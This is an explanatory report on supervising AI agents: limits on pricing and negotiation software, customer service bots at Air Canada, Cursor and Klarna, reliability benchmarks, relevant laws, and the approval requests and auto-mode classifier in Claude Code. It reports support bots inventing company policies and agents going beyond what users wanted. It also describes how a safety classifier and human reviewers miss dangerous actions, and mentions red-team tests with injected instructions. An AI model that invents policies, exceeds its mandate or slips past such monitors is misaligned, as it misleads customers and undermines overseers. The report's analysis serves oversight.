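A 1% discount is worth $1,000. The worst deal the software can make therefore gains the retailer about $507, and the team knows this before the software sends its first message. Checking the range of allowed deals takes perhaps an afternoon, while checking 1,000 finished deals at ten minutes each would take 167 hours.

The danger is a mistake in the range itself. Suppose someone enters 0.1% instead of 1%. The worst permitted deal then brings in $100 and costs $493. If every supplier got that deal, the retailer would lose about $393,000, and the software would escalate none of the deals because each was within its limits. A person reading the deals would probably notice the mistake by the third or fourth. The retailer could get much of that protection cheaply by negotiating with 150 suppliers first, the size of a typical Pactum pilot, and reviewing the results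 before continuing. The same error would then cost at most about $59,000.

Pactum's customers probably would not want to review each deal, judging by the company's own totals. Its software for such campaigns has secured a little over $21 million in discounts in more than 50,000 negotiations, or around $420 each. Many of those negotiations concerned payment dates, so the true benefit is higher, but paying a buyer to review each deal could still use up a good part of it.

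Zillow's managers had also replaced many individual decisions with one general decision, and it went badly. A retailer can calculate what a 1% discount is worth on the day it agrees to the discount, but Zillow learned what a house was worth only when it sold the house. Nobody could therefore have worked out the worst result of a 7% overlay in advance. Reviewing the range suits decisions whose value the company knows at the time, such as standard terms with small suppliers.

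### Hard limits on prices and orders

Software that changes prices or orders stock usually needs four hard limits. If the invented shop lets an agent price and reorder a blender that costs it $90 and sells for $140, it might set them like this:

- **Lowest price:** $95
- **Highest price:** $160
- **Largest change in a day:** 5%
- **Largest order:** 200 blenders, or four weeks of sales

The limits work best together. With only the daily limit, an agent that cut the price by 5% every day would halve it in two weeks. If there were also a minimum price, the software would block the cut on the eighth day, and the daily limit would have given staff a week to notice the falling price. A maximum price catches prices set too high, such as the $48 that the agent Luna set for a $25 book.

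Limits can also conflict. If the supplier raised its price to $150, the agent could raise the shop's price only to $147 on the first day, and the shop would lose money on each blender. The shop has to decide in advance whether the software should then suspend sales or ask a person. As with refunds, the shop also needs a limit on the total, in this case the number of blenders ordered in a week. If the software recalculates "four weeks of sales" for each order, an error in the sales record that increases the order will also raise the limit.

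None of this shows that a price is sensible. A blender priced at $110 is within the limits even when every competitor has run out and the shop could have charged $140.

### What retailers said in 2026

Retailers' public statements in 2026 mostly describe software that analyses and suggests. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) covers Walmart, Target and the instrument chain Guitar Center. TechTarget's *Vendors hawk everything AI; retailers take measured approach* (2026) quotes the heads of BJ's Wholesale Club and Dick's Sporting Goods at a trade show.

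| Retailer | Use described | Does it act without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart, with its assistant Wally | Data entry, analysis and finding causes of problems for merchants | It assists staff |
| Walmart, with Pactum | Negotiating supplier terms | Yes, within set limits, according to Pactum |
| Target | Analysing trends for its own brands | No, it supplies insights |
| BJ's | Planning stock replenishment for very different stores | Not stated |
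| Dick's | A "productivity tool" | Not stated |
| Guitar Center | Sees opportunities in forecasting and stock placement | Still uses conventional purchase orders with suppliers |

Bob Eddy, the chief executive of BJ's, said AI could do in ten seconds a planning task that a good logistics planner finds very hard. He did not say whether anyone approves the orders before they go out.

The companies that sell the tools describe them as more independent. Duvo.ai's software reads suppliers' proposed price changes, estimates what a product should cost and tells the supplier whether the retailer accepts. It calls in a person if the supplier is angry or rejects too many offers. Duvo.ai's chief executive, Tomas Cupr, told Modern Retail that "you cannot expect this to be fully autonomous". The company names the British chain Holland & Barrett as a client, but that does not show which functions the chain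 uses. Another seller, Gain, advises customers to keep a person involved until they trust the software and then to decide how often that person should check it.

Computer Weekly's *AI agents move from experiment to operations in UAE retail* (2026) reports that retailers in the United Arab Emirates are deploying agents in pricing, inventory and merchandising, and that the risks include fragmented data and unapproved AI tools. In the US, TechTarget found that retailers mostly used agents for one task at a time, if they used them at all. The analyst Brendan Witcher told TechTarget that only the very largest chains were early adopters. On this evidence, some software commits a retailer's money in supplier negotiations without a person approving each deal, but the named retailers have not said that agents set their shelf prices this way.

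### Laws on algorithmic pricing

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to state clearly and conspicuously when they use consumers' personal data to affect prices. If Instacart's tests were random, as the company says, the Act may not have required it to disclose them. James nevertheless had "some concerns" about how Instacart tried to comply, because shoppers could reach its pricing disclosures only by clicking fine print.

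The duty is only to inform the customer. A company can meet it without human approval of prices, a log of each price or a way to stop the software. In practice it needs some records, because it must know which data its software read to know whether it owes the customer a notice.

California's law on shared pricing algorithms restricts competitors' use of common software to coordinate their prices. Like New York's Act, it does not require an approval step, a log or a stop mechanism.

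Instacart's price tests also prompted proposals for new laws. The One Fair Price Act, which Senator Ruben Gallego announced on the day the investigation into the tests was published, would ban companies nationwide from using personal data to set individual prices. A Pennsylvania state senator planned a similar bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices, reportedly opened an investigation into Instacart's pricing technology in December 2025. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC that month concerned delivery charges and subscriptions, not the price tests.

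Unlike the market access rule for US brokers, these pricing laws require no automatic check before a retailer's software changes a price. The difference is partly justified because a wrong grocery price does not move a whole market. But a retailer that wants price limits and a usable log for its agent will have to adopt them voluntarily.

### Growth targets and hidden prices

Zillow's managers could count the houses they bought each week, but the losses appeared only months later, when the houses sold. Zillow had a purchase target and a rival ahead of it, so it had reason to treat its pricing experts as a delay. Instacart's retailers could learn from price tests at little risk as long as shoppers saw only their own prices. Hundreds of volunteers had to shop at the same moment to expose the tests.

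Walmart's arrangement gave its controls a better chance of keeping up with the software. The purchasing team has to set limits on the terms Pactum's software may accept before the software can negotiate. The supplier also has to agree to each deal, and will usually object to terms that are unreasonable for its own business. But suppliers have no reason to object when the software concedes too much, so Walmart still has to find those mistakes itself.

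## Customer service agents: Air Canada, Klarna and Cursor

Customer service software can cost a company money even without access to a payment system. Support bots at the airline Air Canada and at Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, each told customers about a rule that did not exist. The Swedish payments company Klarna gave most of its customer chats to an AI assistant that could also handle refunds and returns.

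### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot there stated that customers who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

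According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but did not pay the refund.

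Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the site more than another. The airline's third defence relied on contract terms that it never produced.

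Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation. It owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on its answer. On this reasoning, a company is not automatically liable for every wrong answer, and it might have a defence if it could show how it tested and corrected its chatbot. Air Canada did not even explain what kind of chatbot it used.

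The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The fares and taxes in the decision give damages of $670.88, so two $10 addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

As a small-claims ruling, the decision does not bind other courts. It is also weak evidence about AI agents, because the chat took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the bot may well have followed a script. But the CMA's view that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee leads to the same result.

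A review threshold on refunds would not have prevented the dispute. Air Canada's staff reviewed Moffatt's claim and applied the written policy correctly, but Moffatt had already bought the tickets, relying on the chatbot's answer. To prevent this kind of loss, a company has to check the answers its software gives customers as well as the refunds it pays.

### The policy that Cursor's bot invented

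In April 2025, some Cursor users found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. One wrote to customer support and got an email from an AI bot called "Sam". The email described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, but Cursor had no such policy.

Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Cursor learned of the problem in public. A user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, and other users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell then replied on Reddit, blaming an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and saying the company was investigating a bug that had logged people out.

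Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, quoting The Register, reports that Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the user and began to label AI replies in its support email, but kept AI as the first filter for that email. A label warns customers to be careful but doesn't make the answers more accurate, and after *Moffatt* a label alone probably wouldn't free a company from responsibility for them.

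A spending cap or an approval step for payments would not have stopped Cursor's bot, because it only wrote an email. Anysphere could have required every statement about company policy to link to a published page, which would have helped because no page about a one-device rule existed. Air Canada's chatbot, however, linked to a page that contradicted its answer. Software can easily confirm that a link is present, but checking that the page supports the answer is harder and would take a person or another model, which can make mistakes too.

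Anysphere has continued to use AI for internal support. In December 2025, Truell said an AI help desk was handling 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). That seems safer than using AI for customer support, since employees can more easily check whether a supposed company policy is real.

### Klarna's 700 workers

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant, built on OpenAI's models, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. OpenAI repeats these figures and lists refunds and returns among the tasks the assistant can manage. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* points out that the estimate is unrelated to the 700 employees Klarna laid off in 2022. Klarna did cut back on hiring, and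 it expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

Klarna did not explain how it arrived at 700. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, the number implies this much human work for each conversation:

*700 × 160 × 60 ÷ 2,300,000 ≈ 2.9 minutes*

Klarna said in a press release, as carried in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, that customers resolved requests in less than two minutes with the assistant, compared with 11 minutes previously. The difference would make sense if much of the 11 minutes was spent waiting, or if human agents handled several chats at once. Klarna may also have left out conversations that the assistant started and a person had to finish.

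Klarna also reported in the press release that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which it took as a sign of better accuracy. Repeat inquiries are a reasonable measure of answers that fail to solve a problem. But they would miss a wrong answer like the one Moffatt got, because a customer who believes it has no reason to write again, at least until it causes trouble. At Klarna's volume, an error rate of 1% would mean 23,000 wrong answers a month.

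Accounts often exaggerate Klarna's reversal. The chief executive of a security company told Goldman that in February 2025 Klarna reversed course on replacing all its human agents, after complaints about invented answers. But Klarna had not replaced them all, since by its own figures the assistant did not handle a third of chats. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave Bloomberg a different reason for the change, saying that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna then started recruiting human agents so that customers could always reach a person.

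Klarna kept using the assistant, and in November 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700. The company had therefore expanded automated service while making it easier to reach a person. The two are compatible if people take the cases the assistant handles badly, but Klarna has not published an error rate that would show how well it separates those cases from the rest.

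### Why one good answer proves little

A company choosing an agent may watch it handle a refund correctly and conclude that it works. But an agent that gets such refunds right only half the time would pass that demonstration half the time. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is *p* to the power *k*. At 90%, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

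*0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43*

The agent would therefore make at least one mistake in eight attempts 57% of the time.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced a measure of this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). Researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, were all successes, and average it over all the tasks:

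*pass^k = average of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. A task that an agent gets right in six out of eight runs contributes 15/70, or 21%, to the average for four in a row and zero to the average for eight. The similar-looking pass@k measures whether at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the best, but it doesn't suit customer service, because a customer gets only one answer.

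The power formula works for one task but not for an average over many. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance on every kind of request, so its pass^8, the chance of getting the same request right eight times in a row, is 43%. The second always handles nine out of ten kinds correctly and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is also much easier to control, because the company can send the tenth kind of request to a person.

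*Bank-World* (2026), a test on banking tasks, makes explicit that the independence of errors is also an assumption. In a live business, errors can come in groups. If the company puts an outdated policy in the agent's documents, every customer who asks about it may get the same wrong answer.

### Results on repeated success

Scores have risen since 2024, but the best agents still often fail when they repeat harder tasks they have already done correctly.

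| Test | Model | Succeeds on one attempt | Succeeds every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail (2024) | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 attempts) |
| τ-Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
| τ-Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
| Thinkingbox, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |
| Thinkingbox, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% (20 attempts) |
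| Thinkingbox, August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 attempts) |

The GPT-4o result that *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites comes from the original test, in which an agent helps a simulated customer with a shop order or a flight while following a written policy. Sierra, which developed the tests and sells customer service agents, reports in *τ-knowledge* that top models now regularly score above 80% on these older tasks when given one attempt.

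τ-Banking is a newer and harder member of the same family. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, gave agents 97 tasks at an invented bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. A task requires about 19 of those documents and between nine and ten tool calls on average. In one, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules for that card and its recent transactions mean the agent has to cancel it. The test checks only whether the bank's database is right at the end, so a polite and convincing conversation earns nothing. Even when the researchers handed over the right documents at the start, the best model succeeded on only 39.7% of tasks, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty.

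Newer models do better on a single attempt. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* puts Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 close behind. These scores do not measure how often a model succeeds repeatedly on the same task. A model that averages 51.3% could succeed four times in a row on anywhere from 7% of tasks, if its failures are spread evenly across tasks, to 51%, if it always fails the same ones. Artificial Analysis replaced this test in its overall index of AI models in September 2026, so there may be fewer new scores.

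*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for more recent models on Thinkingbox, a test of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on one attempt but was more than twice as likely to succeed 20 times in a row. Sol completed 86.8% of the tasks at least once, but on well over half of them it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A company would have trouble writing an escalation rule for Sol, because it could not predict failures from the type of task. Astra would be the better choice for this purpose because its failures were more concentrated in particular tasks, but a buyer who compared only single-attempt scores would choose Sol.

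*Bank-World*, from October 2026, shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The Grok model completed 20 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only one task in all eight. The Opus model completed 17 tasks at least once and six in all eight.

Tests like these have their own errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, because the right response in many of them was to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found flaws that lowered scores. Removing faulty airline tasks raised the average rate of five successes in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks, and two independent reviewers checked each τ-Banking task.

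Real customers may be harder to deal with than simulated ones. Some will argue with the agent until it breaks its policy, as Anthropic's employees did with the shopkeeper agent Claudius. Others will phone, and in Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, voice agents succeeded on only 26% to 38% of tasks with background noise, accents and interruptions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reasoned before replying.

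### Setting the point of escalation

Platforms for customer service agents usually let the deployer decide when a person takes over. Intercom's Fin, for instance, offers fixed escalation rules based on data such as customer type, and escalation guidance that the deployer writes in ordinary language for the model to interpret. Salesforce's Agentforce includes a ready-made escalation topic that transfers the conversation to an employee.

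Guidance has the same weakness as a limit written into a prompt. Sierra found that when a simulated customer grew more frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents again and found the procedure for handing the case over, while weaker models kept to their original plan. A fixed rule that transferred the customer after a second complaint would have worked with all of these models.

A refund cap, like the $100 limit in the invented shop, should apply to each customer's total refunds as well as to each payment. Otherwise, an agent could pay the same person $90 three times. The cap also needs to cover store credits, which rose in Anthropic's office shop as discounts fell.

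Some topics should go to a person whatever the amount. Bereavement, threats of legal action and suspected fraud are obvious candidates, and a company can identify others by testing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial firms set minimum acceptable results before testing and run each test repeatedly. It keeps success, rule compliance and severity of errors separate because a single combined score could hide a serious weakness. A shop could do the same for each topic, and leave to the agent only those where it succeeded in, say, 19 of 20 runs and never broke a rule. Setting the minimum first makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

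Employees can then sample closed cases for mistakes that no rule caught. A random sample is poor at finding a new problem. If a support desk answers 1,000 emails in a day and five contain the same invented policy, a random sample of 50 has only about a 23% chance of including one of them, and the reviewer would also have to know that the policy doesn't exist. The desk would catch more of these mistakes if it also reviewed every case on a subject that its help pages don't cover. Such a review would probably have included Cursor's logouts on the first day. Some software, such as Zendesk's, can score every conversation automatically, but a model that scores another model's answers may miss the same mistakes.

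An escalation also has to reach someone who can act. If a company cuts its staff to match the agent's average workload, customers will face a long queue when a fault sends thousands of them to human agents at once. Klarna's return to recruiting suggests that it is hard to judge how many human agents a company needs from the share of chats that software can finish.

### Laws on automated decisions about individuals

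Most customer service answers fall outside the laws on automated decisions, which cover only decisions with serious consequences for a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a lender's automatic refusal of credit as an example, but a wrongly refused $60 refund would rarely qualify.

| Law | Which decisions count | Right to human review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, where the decision rests on a contract or on consent |
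| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement | Yes |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | On lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Not always; a company can offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out |
| Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024 | Consequential ones on subjects such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare | Yes, on appeal against an adverse decision, if technically feasible |

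Article 22 prohibits a company from making such a decision by software alone unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person may ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The UK has kept these safeguards but relaxed the prohibition, which now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A British lender can therefore automate more decisions than before, provided it tells people and lets them challenge the result.

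These laws still cover a decision if an employee only clicks "approve". European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Approval from an employee who accepts every refund an agent proposes would be equally poor evidence of human involvement, though the law would rarely apply to a refund.

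In California, companies already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply. They must give notice before using it and, on request, explain how it reached a decision. Given the choice between offering an opt-out and a human appeal, many companies will probably choose the appeal, because they can keep the automated process for everyone who doesn't complain.

Colorado's act is the least settled of the four. The legislature postponed the act's start to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so a company needs to check how much of the 2024 text still applies. Some decisions these laws cover, such as assessing whether a person can repay a loan, are also high-risk uses under the EU AI Act.

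None of these laws would cover Air Canada's chatbot or Cursor's bot, since each misstated a general rule and made no decision about an individual. Consumer law fills much of the gap. The CMA's 2026 guidance on agents applies to a business's dealings with consumers however small the sum, and the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying law. The guidance gives customers no right to have a person review their case, but the regular checks it recommends also protect customers who never complain.

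### Who found the mistakes

Neither Air Canada nor Anysphere is known to have found its bot's mistake before a customer did. Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot 86 days after the chat, while Cursor's users found the mistake within a few days because they compared their emails in public. Companies are used to putting controls on payments, but these bots produced only text, which seemed harmless before customers acted on it.

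*Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, praises Klarna for launching its customer service assistant "in record time". The savings were easy to count from the start, and after one month Klarna published the number of workers the assistant stood in for. Its chief executive acknowledged the loss of quality about 15 months later.

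## Approval requests: what users of a coding agent do with them

The best measurements of how people answer an agent's requests for approval come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before most of these actions by default. Anthropic runs the product and can count the answers, so its figures describe behaviour, whereas the business surveys mostly recorded opinions. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in the results.

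### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish, and includes a sample of 500,000 sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. For privacy reasons, a Claude model classified this material, and Anthropic's staff did not read it.

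New users of Claude Code used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

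This is plausible, but the two trends don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. The experienced group is also unusual, because the auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and they had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the study's publication in February.

Users often interrupt the agent for reasons other than catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, they stopped it to correct it or supply missing technical context, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users stop the agent to correct it or supply context in about 3% of turns.

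For the other companies' agents, Anthropic estimated that:

- 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval
- 73% had a person involved in some way
- 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound on what was visible in the data, because the model sometimes detected a person when there was none. The figure excludes later reviews in customers' own systems, which Anthropic can't see. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

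Software engineering made up nearly half of these tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Counting calls exaggerates the difference because one programming task can take hundreds of them, but the study is still mostly about code.

### Automated review becomes the default

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual users for approval by default. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August unless the user or an administrator had set something else. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan could still choose. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

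In auto mode, software decides which actions go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, describes the steps:

1. Reading and searching need no check. Neither do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo later.
2. Most other actions, including commands, go to a classifier, a separate use of an AI model that makes a quick first judgement and leans towards blocking.
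3. If the first judgement is to block, the model reasons through the case and makes a final decision.
4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't get an action approved by arguing for it. That could happen between the shopkeeper and its AI chief executive in Anthropic's office shop.

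### What 97% approval proves

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that users approve 97% of permission requests, which it takes as a sign that many click without reading. The number alone can't establish this. If a share *b* of all requests is bad and users refuse 3% of requests, the share that is both bad and approved lies in this range:

*b − 3% ≤ bad and approved ≤ b*

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code is compatible with excellent review or with none, because nobody has published the share of requests that are bad. If 3% are bad, users may have refused exactly those, or they may have refused three harmless requests in every hundred and approved all three bad ones. If 10% are bad, users approved at least seven bad requests in every hundred, however carefully they read.

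Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. The difference may reflect what users are asked to approve as much as how much attention they pay. A developer can reject a harmless plan because another approach would be better, but has little reason to reject a request to run a routine test.

Users' settings are more informative than the 97% figure, which excludes every action for which the user had already turned off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all such requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or set the program to stop requesting permission for commands. About 48% of command-line users had written standing permissions so broad that they allowed almost any command.

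### Testing the reviewers with dangerous commands

Researchers can measure how much reviewers catch only by planting requests known to be bad. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Only six testers refused a command that auto mode allowed.

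Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each person faced only one dangerous command, so part of the drop could come from differences between people. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a year's work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss most of them.

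Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task. The comparison also depends on the system flagging both kinds of session equally well.

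Anthropic's earlier assessment, in March, was more modest. Its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic called switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

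Two outside organisations tested auto mode at Anthropic's request, and neither test included human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented harmful actions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its attacks succeeded in auto mode. But Anthropic's newest models had resisted almost all of these attacks with the checks switched off, so auto mode contributed little to this result.

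There are few fully independent tests. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six existing approval systems, including auto mode, with one of their own. On one set of tasks, harm still occurred in at least 14.8% of cases under each of the six existing systems. They ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the result does not measure the product Anthropic sells.

People did better in an experiment outside programming. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting files. Seven went beyond the task. The published totals imply that people asked to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of those seven, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%,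 a difference that could be due to chance.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, blocking about 40% of unwanted actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the unwanted actions that went through did so because a participant approved them when asked.

The gap between 60% and 13.6% probably has a lot to do with how often requests were bad. More than a third of the requests Yan's participants saw were bad, and the session was short. Anthropic's testers saw a bad request after a run of harmless ones, which is closer to an ordinary working day.

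### How many reviewers a company would need

An invented company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one:

*10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours*

Reviewing all 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take 14 full-time reviewers, assuming six hours of reviewing per person. A review threshold that sends 3% of the actions to reviewers reduces the work to 300 actions and 2.5 hours, but leaves the other 9,700 unreviewed.

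Whether this is a good trade depends on which 3% of actions the threshold selects. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions are bad and a well-chosen threshold selects 80 of them. The table uses the catch rates of Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants as a low and a high estimate.

| Actions reviewed | Hours | Bad actions among them | Caught at 13.6% | Caught at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 83 | 100 | 14 | 60 |
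| 300 from a well-chosen threshold | 2.5 | 80 | 11 | 48 |
| 300 at random | 2.5 | 3 | Fewer than 1 | 2 |

The good threshold catches most of the bad actions that full review would, in a thirtieth of the time. In practice it might do better, because more than a quarter of the requests in the queue would be bad, which would give reviewers a reason to stay alert. They could also spend two minutes on each request and still finish in ten hours. But the company can only learn that its threshold misses 20 bad actions a day by checking some of the 9,700 actions that skip review.

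It can also reduce the number of actions that need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. The same reduction would shorten the invented company's full review to about 13 hours. This depends on someone setting the sandbox's boundaries correctly.

### Habit or selective supervision

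This evidence could mean that users come to approve requests out of habit, or that experienced users supervise better because they save their attention for when it matters. Surveys of developers support parts of both interpretations.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. But 77% said they looked more closely when the agent asked to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 69% said they interrupted or redirected it when necessary. This is how selective supervision should work, if people do what they report.

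Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Those who gave the agent more autonomy tended to approve its requests less carefully and did not use more safeguards to compensate. Only 20% logged or audited what the agent did, so most would have trouble finding a bad action afterwards.

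The same developers mainly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A person watching the screen can notice over several minutes that the agent is solving the wrong problem, but a deletion may finish before anyone reacts. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is longer than most people will watch.

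Even an attentive user may not learn enough from an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

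The evidence suggests that users approve single dangerous commands out of habit. Selective supervision probably keeps longer tasks on course, but nobody has shown that it catches the dangerous actions that approval requests are meant to stop. A researcher could test this by planting harmless copies of such actions in auto-approved sessions and counting how many users stop them in time.

### Anthropic's case that users are too cautious

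Anthropic also argues that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". This conflicts with the claim that deployment has outpaced control. The research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted around 45 minutes. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

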